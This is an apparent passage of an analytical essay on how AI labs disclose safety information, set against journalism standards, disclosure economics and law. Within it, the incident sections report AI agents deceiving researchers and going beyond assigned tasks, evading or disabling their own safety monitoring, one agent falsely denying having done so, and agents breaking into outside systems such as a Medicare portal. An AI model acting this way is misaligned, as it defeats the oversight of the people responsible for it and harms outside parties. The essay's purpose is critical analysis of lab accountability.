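Kovach and Rosenstiel wanted editors to decide in advance whether they would repeat an unproven charge because others had published it. OpenAI has made the equivalent decision, and it allows a rival's conduct to affect its safety requirements. OpenAI writes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

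To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, to avoid what it calls "a race to the bottom on safety".

Even with these conditions, the clause could lead labs to weaken their safeguards almost to the level of a less careful rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 70%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 75% and still be the more careful company, although 25 times as many dangerous requests would get through. It would have to argue that this hardly mattered because the people it used to refuse could already go to the rival. If every lab adopted the same clause, the least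 careful lab would set the standard for the others, which would only have to do slightly better.

That argument has some force for misuse, if the rival's model is as capable and as easy to obtain. It does not apply to harm that a model causes on its own, because a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's agents less likely to break into somebody's computers.

The duty to announce a change is stricter than anything the press faces, since an outlet that repeats an unchecked rumour doesn't have to tell its audience that it has lowered its standards. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its September posts about Astra. The clause is therefore evidence that OpenAI expected it would be hard to be the only lab keeping to its rules, but it doesn't show that competition has already lowered OpenAI's standards.

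### Rules that change quietly

A lab can avoid breaking a rule by rewriting it. Some rewriting is justified, because a threshold may refer to tests that no longer measure anything useful. But Kovach and Rosenstiel's remedy requires the public to know what the standard is. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of this rewriting readers could learn about from the labs themselves.

Zhu collected 43 versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks, along with any explanations the developers had published for their revisions. Zhu then traced individual commitments, such as a promise to run a certain kind of test, through 12 revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, how strongly it bound the company, or what a bad result would lead to.

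Developers had explained eight of the 12 revisions. For each material change in those eight, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. The table gives Zhu's counts.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Announced | Announced only in general terms | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
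| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
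| All eight | 392 | 187 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

The developers left out 30% of the changes altogether. They covered another 34% only with a general remark, for instance that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive, so a reader would have to compare two long documents to find the details. These two groups make up Zhu's main figure of 64%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for any of them.

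Some of the changes that the companies left out of their summaries were important. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research had given doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to continue enabling outside research and government access. In 2025 it reduced this to a clause about outside testing that it could apply at its discretion, and it did not mention this in its 12-item list of changes. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, had already warned readers not to rely on that list.

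Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, came out in 2026 and contained more material changes than any other revision in the study. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made regardless of what other labs did. But it never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its commitments on security audits to another document without telling readers where to look.

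Excluding new commitments, three-quarters of the changes across all 12 revisions weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Developers did not fully announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. Carelessness alone would probably affect both kinds equally, so the difference suggests some self-interest. Zhu does not infer intent, and points out that the people who write the explanations may simply be most enthusiastic about what they have added.

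The figures depend heavily on judgement. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu, who designed the categories, settled the disputes. Other coders often disagreed about whether an explanation was full or general, but seldom about whether it mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments lowers the figures to 20% and 49%. Nobody has made the same count for newspapers' codes of conduct or for safety rules in other industries, so it is hard to know whether AI labs are unusually bad.

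Publishing a copy with every change marked is an easy remedy. Anthropic did this for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu checked one of these copies and found that it showed all five material changes, including two that Anthropic's written summaries had not fully announced. Any company can produce such a copy in minutes, so lack of time is a poor excuse for not publishing one.

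### Launches and training runs that labs stopped

Labs did hold back valuable models in 2026. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

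Beaumont called the decision a delay, whereas Gangwar called it a cancellation. Later events fit a cancellation better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, gave safety results for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The next Astra model was GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card is dated 17 November. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer for a better Astra. OpenAI lost some weeks of sales from an upgrade but could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. A week before the decision, it had also paused training of its most advanced models.

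Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, which began in April, lasted somewhat longer. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the general release on 9 June of a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales.

On 30 November, Amodei announced another delay at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). To improve security and alignment, the company had postponed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A lab can keep running smaller experiments and apply what it learns when the large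 run begins, so postponing one run may delay later progress by much less than the length of the postponement.

| Model | What the lab stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI) | Some advanced training | Two weeks, and longer for some large runs | Smaller-scale work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | An October launch | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
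| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | General release | About two months, until Claude Fable 5 | Use by selected organisations |
| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

A lab can have good reasons to withhold a model and still benefit from looking responsible. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its power, so a sceptic can see these decisions as publicity. OpenAI announced its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when an example of self-restraint was especially useful. But the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and a report that a new model deceives the company's own researchers is an odd way to promote it. In the case of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI's later review supported much of what Anthropic had claimed about the danger.

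It is less clear that rules set in advance led to the four decisions. Only the August slowdown came with a public reference to a threshold. OpenAI's framework does require a report on misalignment safeguards for a model as capable as Astra, so a written rule may have led to the September decision, but Jain spoke only of a "bar". Amodei said no incident had prompted the pretraining delay. The decisions seem to have come mostly from the managers' own caution, and their successors may be less cautious.

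By the autumn, even a lab with no written rules would also have had reason to wait. After the Hugging Face break-in, another serious incident would have harmed a lab much more, and Altman and other industry leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown. In the model of a publisher's trade-off, the loss from an error had risen and the threat from rivals may have fallen.

The restriction on Mythos Preview is better evidence of restraint under competition. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and it did about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking tests. Anthropic could have argued that its restriction no longer protected anyone, which is similar to the argument OpenAI's rival-release clause would allow, but it kept the restriction until June.

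### Correcting a claim and correcting a product

A newspaper correction identifies a false statement and supplies the true one. The event hasn't changed, so readers know the first report was wrong. A lab may change the model as well as the document, so readers have to work out whether an earlier safety claim was false or is just out of date.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it noted that it was still working on how the model responded to people in mental or emotional distress. It updated the model on 3 October and published the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* on 27 October. With the help of more than 170 mental health experts, it had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

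The same figure means that the earlier version gave roughly three to five times as many unsatisfactory responses as the new one. A newspaper would have had to lead with the fault, whereas OpenAI could lead with the improvement. But OpenAI had warned readers at launch that the work was unfinished, and it published the August version's test results beside the new version's, so readers could see how much worse the old one had been. Some system cards now also list their own revisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has a change log.

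OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment makes such repairs a normal part of selling a model. Live news channels similarly broadcast an early version of a story and improve it on air. But viewers who switched off Sky News too early never learned that the cockpit attack had not happened, whereas a lab that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, including those who never heard of the fault. A lab cannot do this for a model whose weights people have downloaded.

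To correct a fault after release, a lab still has to notice it. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when customers let it use tools, and can automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI published this on the day of the launch, which is the kind of openness about gaps that Jarvis wanted from journalists. The findings also weaken the case for fixing problems after release, because some problems may be harder to detect.

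Iterative deployment is also a poor fit for the dangers in OpenAI's own framework. One of the five criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm would be felt immediately or that nobody could feasibly remedy it. By OpenAI's definition, a later correction cannot repair these harms, which gives some support to Robinson's complaint about trial and error. Gradual release is better suited to faults like GPT-5's poor responses to distress. Those responses can still do lasting harm to the person who receives them, but OpenAI can learn from early cases in time to protect many others.

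### Incidents disclosed months later

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. This compares well with newspapers, which correct only a small fraction of their errors. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company described two more cases on 20 October, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

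Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, so the public learned of them several months late. In one, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

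Some delay is reasonable. A company may discover an incident long after it happened, as Anthropic did when it found transcripts that its first search had missed, and a hasty disclosure can be wrong. The company is responsible only for the delay after its staff find out. But the owner of a breached system needs only a short warning to start checking for damage, and the company can send that before it understands why its agent misbehaved.

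A late correction matters less for most capability claims than for safety claims. Weil's post about the Erdős problems misled people for a few days and embarrassed OpenAI. Someone who buys a model because of a misleading benchmark score can switch to another one. But a false belief that a model is safe exposes people to harm for as long as the belief lasts, and the number of people exposed grows as more people use the model.

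Suppose an agent breaks into an outside system once in every million tasks. Customers give it one million tasks a week in the first month, two million in the second and four million in the third. If each month has four weeks, the agent will cause about 28 break-ins. If the lab disclosed the fault and stopped the agent after the first week, there would be about one.

The lab would have reason to disclose the fault even though correcting it privately would prevent the same break-ins. Other labs may have agents with the same fault, and customers may have given an agent access to sensitive data because they believed it would stay within its instructions. Outsiders are also less likely to find such errors themselves. Bloom ran the list of problems, so he could refute Weil, but the operator of a breached portal may not know about the breach until the lab tells them.

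## Buyers, regulators and the public as readers

News outlets earn money from attention, through advertising or subscriptions, while labs earn money when people use their models. Kovach and Rosenstiel's critique rests on competition for a mass audience, so it may not apply to companies that write mainly for business customers and regulators. Unlike a casual cable news viewer, a bank choosing a model can hire experts to test it, and a regulator can ask for the evidence behind a claim.

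### Who the readers are

Labs write different documents for different audiences. Nobody seems to have measured who reads each one, so the table's pairings of documents with readers are inferred from what the documents contain.

| Document | Likely main readers | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post | Customers, programmers, journalists, possible recruits | Whether the model is worth trying |
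| System card | Safety researchers, regulators, large customers' security staff | Whether the model is safe enough to use or allow |
| Safety framework | Regulators, lawmakers, the lab's own staff | Whether the lab has adequate rules and follows them |
| Model report under the EU Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Whether the lab has dealt with serious risks |
| Prospectus | Investors and their lawyers | Whether to buy shares |

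Revenue is better evidence of whom a lab has to please. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue came from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, with none from advertising. Metered use supplied 80% of revenue in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Individual programmers can also pay by use, so metered use doesn't exactly measure revenue from businesses, but PitchBook (2026) put the business share at 80% too. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) adds that more than 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 a year and that the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue.

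OpenAI depends more on the public. It began 2026 with about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that most revenue now came from businesses, according to a CNBC report that IT之家 relayed in *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). In December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to put revenue ahead of user numbers. *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) reports that he wrote that OpenAI would "sometimes build for people and companies who can pay for a new capability" before offering it to everyone.

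But the same article puts ChatGPT's audience at about 1.2 billion people a week, most of whom pay nothing. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion by the end of 2025, the kind of target a broadcaster might set. OpenAI also began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, so it now sells its users' attention to advertisers as well as selling software.

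Consumers and business buyers are often the same people. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that more than 60% of American AI users say they use AI for work. Someone who likes ChatGPT at home may ask an employer to pay for it, so publicity aimed at the general public can also win business contracts. Anthropic has less of this advantage. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use its Claude models in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini.

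The stock market has given labs another public audience. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reported that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors. Those shares could be worth about $16 billion. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in June, and OpenAI expects to list in 2027. Traders react to an announcement within minutes, before any customer has finished testing the model, so a listing may bring back some of the pressure for speed that business customers would otherwise relieve.

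Labs also write for people other than customers. A gold medal in mathematics may attract researchers, even if it is of little use to an insurance company. Recruitment matters to companies that lose senior people as often as OpenAI did in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists the heads of ethics and safety among those who left while OpenAI was trying to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Voters matter too, because they influence the people who write AI laws. In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

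The objection is therefore mostly right about Anthropic's customers and about half right about OpenAI's. It applies less to launch posts, which reach all these groups at once, than to long technical documents that few members of the public will read.

### What buyers learn by using a model

Even expert buyers can judge only some of what a lab tells them. In 1970, Phillip Nelson introduced the category of experience goods, products whose quality people learn by using them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in 1973, for products that buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. Car repairs are a common example, because the owner can tell that the car runs but not whether the replaced part was ever faulty.

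Many capabilities are experience goods, which buyers can judge by using them. Suppose one model completes 70% of a company's programming tasks and another completes 60%. If the company tries both on the same 200 tasks, it should see about 140 successes from the first and 120 from the second, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce. If a launch post had claimed that the second model was better, the company would soon find out that the claim was wrong.

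Customers can also leave. According to Franzen, much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported, using data from the payments company Ramp, that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business customers in April, but that some of these customers might switch to cheaper models. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew 45% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly blames the slowdown on models that compared poorly with OpenAI's in practical use, though he also mentions data-retention rules and the season. In the model of a race to publish, customers who can leave make an error more damaging, so a lab spends longer checking.

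Safety is often a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge it well even after use, because the worst failures are rare. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in 500,000 tasks, and a safer rival does so once in 5 million. A company that gives the worse agent 50,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. The chance is 99% with the safer one. The company can therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record about which agent it bought. If a failure happens, the company may not notice it, particularly if the agent gives a false account of what it did.

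Buyers can check some safety claims. A bank can spend a week trying to trick a customer-service agent into revealing account details and learn from the result, because each attempt takes little effort and success is obvious. But a bank can't run a comparable test of whether a model would help a stranger make a virus.

It also has less reason to try, because much of the harm would fall on others. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents affected Hugging Face and the Australian government, which were not the customers. Suppose a company can save $100,000 a year by choosing a riskier model that causes an extra $1 million of expected harm, 5% of which falls on the company. The saving exceeds the company's $50,000 share of the harm, so it picks the riskier model, although everyone together is $900,000 worse off.

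Liability would change this calculation by making the company pay for more of the harm. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, and whether contractual limits on liability will hold. A cautious customer might therefore demand more evidence about safety. But Anthropic also warned that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe, as Dina reports. If the damage exceeded what the lab, its customers and their insurers could pay, none of them would have a financial reason to prevent all of it.

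### Why silence should give a lab away

Buyers would not need to observe safety themselves if labs had to reveal it to make a sale. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how this could happen without a disclosure law. Their argument begins with a suspicious buyer who wonders why a seller with good news would keep quiet.

Suppose five labs each sell one model, with safety scores from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest. Each lab knows its model's score and can prove it at no cost. It may stay silent but cannot lie. Buyers know there is one model at each score but not which model has which score, and they pay according to the safety they expect.

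| Models still silent | Safety buyers expect from a silent lab | Labs that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

If all five labs are silent, buyers treat every model as average. The labs with safety scores of 4 and 5 can charge more by proving their scores, so they disclose them. Buyers then know that a silent lab has a 3 at best and lower their expectations to 2, which gives the lab with a 3 a reason to disclose. The lab with a 2 follows so that buyers won't suspect it has a 1. Only the lab with a 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer its score.

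This would solve a problem that *Warp Speed* left open, which is how audiences would recognise a careful outlet. In Grossman and Milgrom's argument, each lab would disclose information to distinguish itself from worse labs.

### Why silence often protects labs

In 2025, labs left out many facts that sceptical buyers should have forced them to reveal, such as what test score would have worried the labs. The argument that sceptical buyers force disclosure requires several conditions that safety claims often fail to meet.

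Labs cannot always prove what they know, because the available tests are often too weak. If a safer lab cannot prove that it is safer, a less safe lab can publish the same reassuring claim. Buyers then have to treat both alike, and the safer lab gains little from writing a more careful report.

Buyers also need to know that the lab has the information. Suppose each score is equally likely and half of all labs never ran the test. A silent lab may have a bad result or no result. Buyers would expect a score of about 2.6 from it, so labs with a 1 or a 2 would do better by staying silent. A rule that made labs list the tests they had run would stop them from passing off a bad result as a missing one, even if they could still withhold the scores.

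Disclosure also has drawbacks. A detailed result may help a rival or an attacker, or give a lawyer something to quote. If these drawbacks are as bad for a lab as a 0.6-point drop in its score, the lab with a 2 ends up with the equivalent of 1.4 if it discloses and 1.5 if it stays silent. It therefore stays silent, and buyers cannot tell it from the worst lab.

Readers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, a 2021 paper by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, tested this in the laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The second player earned more when the guess was close, while the first earned more when it was high.

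Grossman and Milgrom's argument predicts that every player with a 2 or more will reveal it. Players did reveal high numbers but often withheld low ones, and guessers who heard nothing guessed too high on average. The players who kept quiet had judged their opponents well. A player with a 2 gains by saying nothing if the guesser will guess 2.5.

Guessers became more sceptical when the researchers told them the true number after each round. A company that uses a model for programming gets this kind of feedback every day. One that relies on a lab's silence about biological weapons may never get any, so misplaced trust could last much longer. The experiment used simple numbers and players with no expertise, so a large company's security staff would probably be more suspicious. But it also ruled out lying and made disclosure free, which are generous assumptions for labs.

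The evidence from real labs is mixed. The most open companies in the 2025 transparency index sell mainly to businesses, and Anthropic met almost every indicator that OpenAI did, and several more. Both findings are what one would expect if business buyers demand information. Yet Anthropic scored only in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI all want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. The researchers don't expect market forces to improve several of the weakest areas.

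Large customers may also get evidence under a confidentiality agreement. This would protect them just as well as a published report would, but it would not help outsiders whom the customers' agents might harm.

### What the law adds

Regulators can demand evidence that a lab would rather withhold, and courts can punish the lab for false claims. American law gives them little such power over news. The First Amendment generally prevents the government from making a newspaper prove a story before printing it. Under the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a public official who sues for libel must show that the publisher knew a story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Fox News paid Dominion Voting Systems $787.5 million in 2023 to settle a case about false election claims, but Dominion had a case because the claims were about the company, and viewers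 who had merely believed them had no similar case.

Companies have much less First Amendment protection when they describe a product they are selling, and none when the description is misleading. A launch post is plainly this kind of speech. A safety report is a harder case because it also contains opinions about matters of public concern. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked California from making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because this compelled them to express opinions. A lab could make a similar argument against having to give its opinion on catastrophic risk, but the argument would be weaker against having to report which tests it ran.

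The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has a rule that closely resembles a journalism of verification. Since the 1970s it has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so an unsupported claim breaks the rule even if it turns out to be true. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate. The order required Workado to have evidence for its future claims but did not fine it.

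In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that the demand it received also covered privacy and product safety. The FTC later sought testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC is still gathering evidence, and a subpoena does not mean that a company has broken the law.

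State governments have gone further by suing OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. The suits are pending and could establish how far a general assurance of safety counts as a factual promise to consumers, who are much less able than a bank to test it.

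The European Union's AI Act relies more on information that a lab gives officials privately. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, as well as for breaking the safety rules.

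Labs can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, justifying in detail why the risks are acceptable and describing foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Such a report would fill the gap in OpenAI's biology results for o3, but mainly for officials, because the public may see only a summary.

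These powers have not yet led to a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations of both over the agents that hacked other organisations, and that it might open them in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the exemption applied. If it does, some of the most dangerous things that labs do will be outside the law that gives officials the most access to evidence.

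California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This should make it harder to defend quiet revisions like those Zhu found. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

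Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Northern Public Radio, 2026). Lawmakers modelled it on the laws in California and New York. Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to pass something similar but had been unwilling (Dougherty, 2026). The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) described this requirement before the signing.

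The Illinois law, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor therefore checks whether the lab has done what the law demands, such as publishing a framework, not whether its model is safe, so a lab whose own rules are weak might pass. The audit could still expose a false statement about which safeguards the lab uses, which no customer could discover alone.

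Penalties differ enormously in size. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, an amount Anthropic earned about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. An EU fine of 3% of Anthropic's revenue would have been about $138 million for 2025 and roughly $1 billion for the first nine months of 2026. A small fine can still matter if it comes with a public finding that a lab misled people, but a company with many billions in sales is unlikely to delay a launch to avoid the fine itself.

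### Promises to investors

Securities law may give labs a stronger reason to be accurate. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a prospectus that contains a materially false statement or omits a required material fact, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Officials do not check the claims in advance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The company, its directors and its banks must check the claims themselves, because they may have to pay if the claims are wrong.

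Many safety claims are opinions, such as a judgement that a risk is low. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a prospectus is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company omits important facts about how it reached the opinion and a reasonable investor would have expected a different basis. This resembles the test of depth, since it depends on whether readers got a fair idea of the evidence behind a conclusion.

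Once a company's shares trade publicly, investors can also sue over claims made elsewhere, including in a launch post or system card, but they have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Anthropic has been in this position since November and SpaceX since June, and OpenAI will be if it lists.

The protection is for shareholders, however, and damages depend on how much money they lost. An agent that broke into a small hospital's computers might do great harm without affecting its maker's share price. A securities case would then give the hospital nothing, even if the lab had exaggerated how well its safeguards worked.

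### Writing for the lawyers

The same laws can make publications worse to read. When an official has a list of questions, a lab has reason to answer those and little else. The transparency index's researchers got companies to disclose more by asking, but this did not make the companies open in general. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The average score rose by 21 points, but most of that gain disappeared in 2025, when the researchers changed many of the questions. Even AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

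A lab could likewise give evaluators the 20 business days that the EU's Code treats as appropriate, but defeat the purpose by providing a connection too slow for serious testing. Officials can reduce this problem by asking for reasons, as the Code does, because a lab cannot easily reuse an explanation that depends on one model's results.

Legal caution can also lead a lab to publish less. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a half-truth can break the main American rule against securities fraud, but complete silence does not. If a lab's lawyers think an optional paragraph about a worrying test has a 2% chance of causing a lawsuit that would cost $50 million, publishing it has an expected cost of $1 million. The lab may gain nothing by being candid, so the lawyers will probably cut the paragraph. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith is one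 way to limit this effect. Another is to require the paragraph, so that omitting it also carries a risk.

A prospectus tends to have the opposite fault. Listing a risk helps protect a company from investors who later complain that they weren't warned, so its lawyers include nearly everything. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) mentions warnings ranging from a conflict with the Trump administration to AI systems acting on their own. Mowshowitz calls such documents "mostly repetitious boilerplate". A reader can find a true account of a serious danger in a prospectus without learning that it is more serious than the risks listed around it, which is a failure of proportion.

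Legal duties can still lead labs to disclose facts they would be unlikely to advertise. Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. The figure matters for safety because it suggests how much revenue a lab might lose by strictly enforcing its own rules.

### When danger is good for business

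A warning usually reduces a company's sales, but an AI lab may benefit from one. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version because people might misuse it. OpenAI published the full model nine months later, writing that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Withholding the model may have been sensible given what OpenAI knew, but it also attracted far more attention than a routine release would have.

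Warnings can serve political aims too. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control. Suppose a new law costs every lab $5 million a year. That is almost 1% of revenue for a lab that takes in $600 million, but less than 0.02% for one that takes in $30 billion. An established company could therefore support the law out of self-interest and describe its motive as safety.

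Amodei replied that month that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no interest in harming them. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. His reply answers the charge about small start-ups well, but it is less convincing for a rival just above the limit, or for developers who fear that later laws will restrict models anyone can download.

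Labs can also point to people who warn of the same dangers without having a model to sell. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, also signed it. Their agreement makes it unlikely that labs invented the concern to sell products, though it does not prove that the danger is real.

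The commercial motive is strongest when a warning is also a capability claim, because a security company may want to buy a model that is exceptionally good at hacking. Readers should be more suspicious of such warnings and look for signs that the lab gave something up because it believed them, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview.

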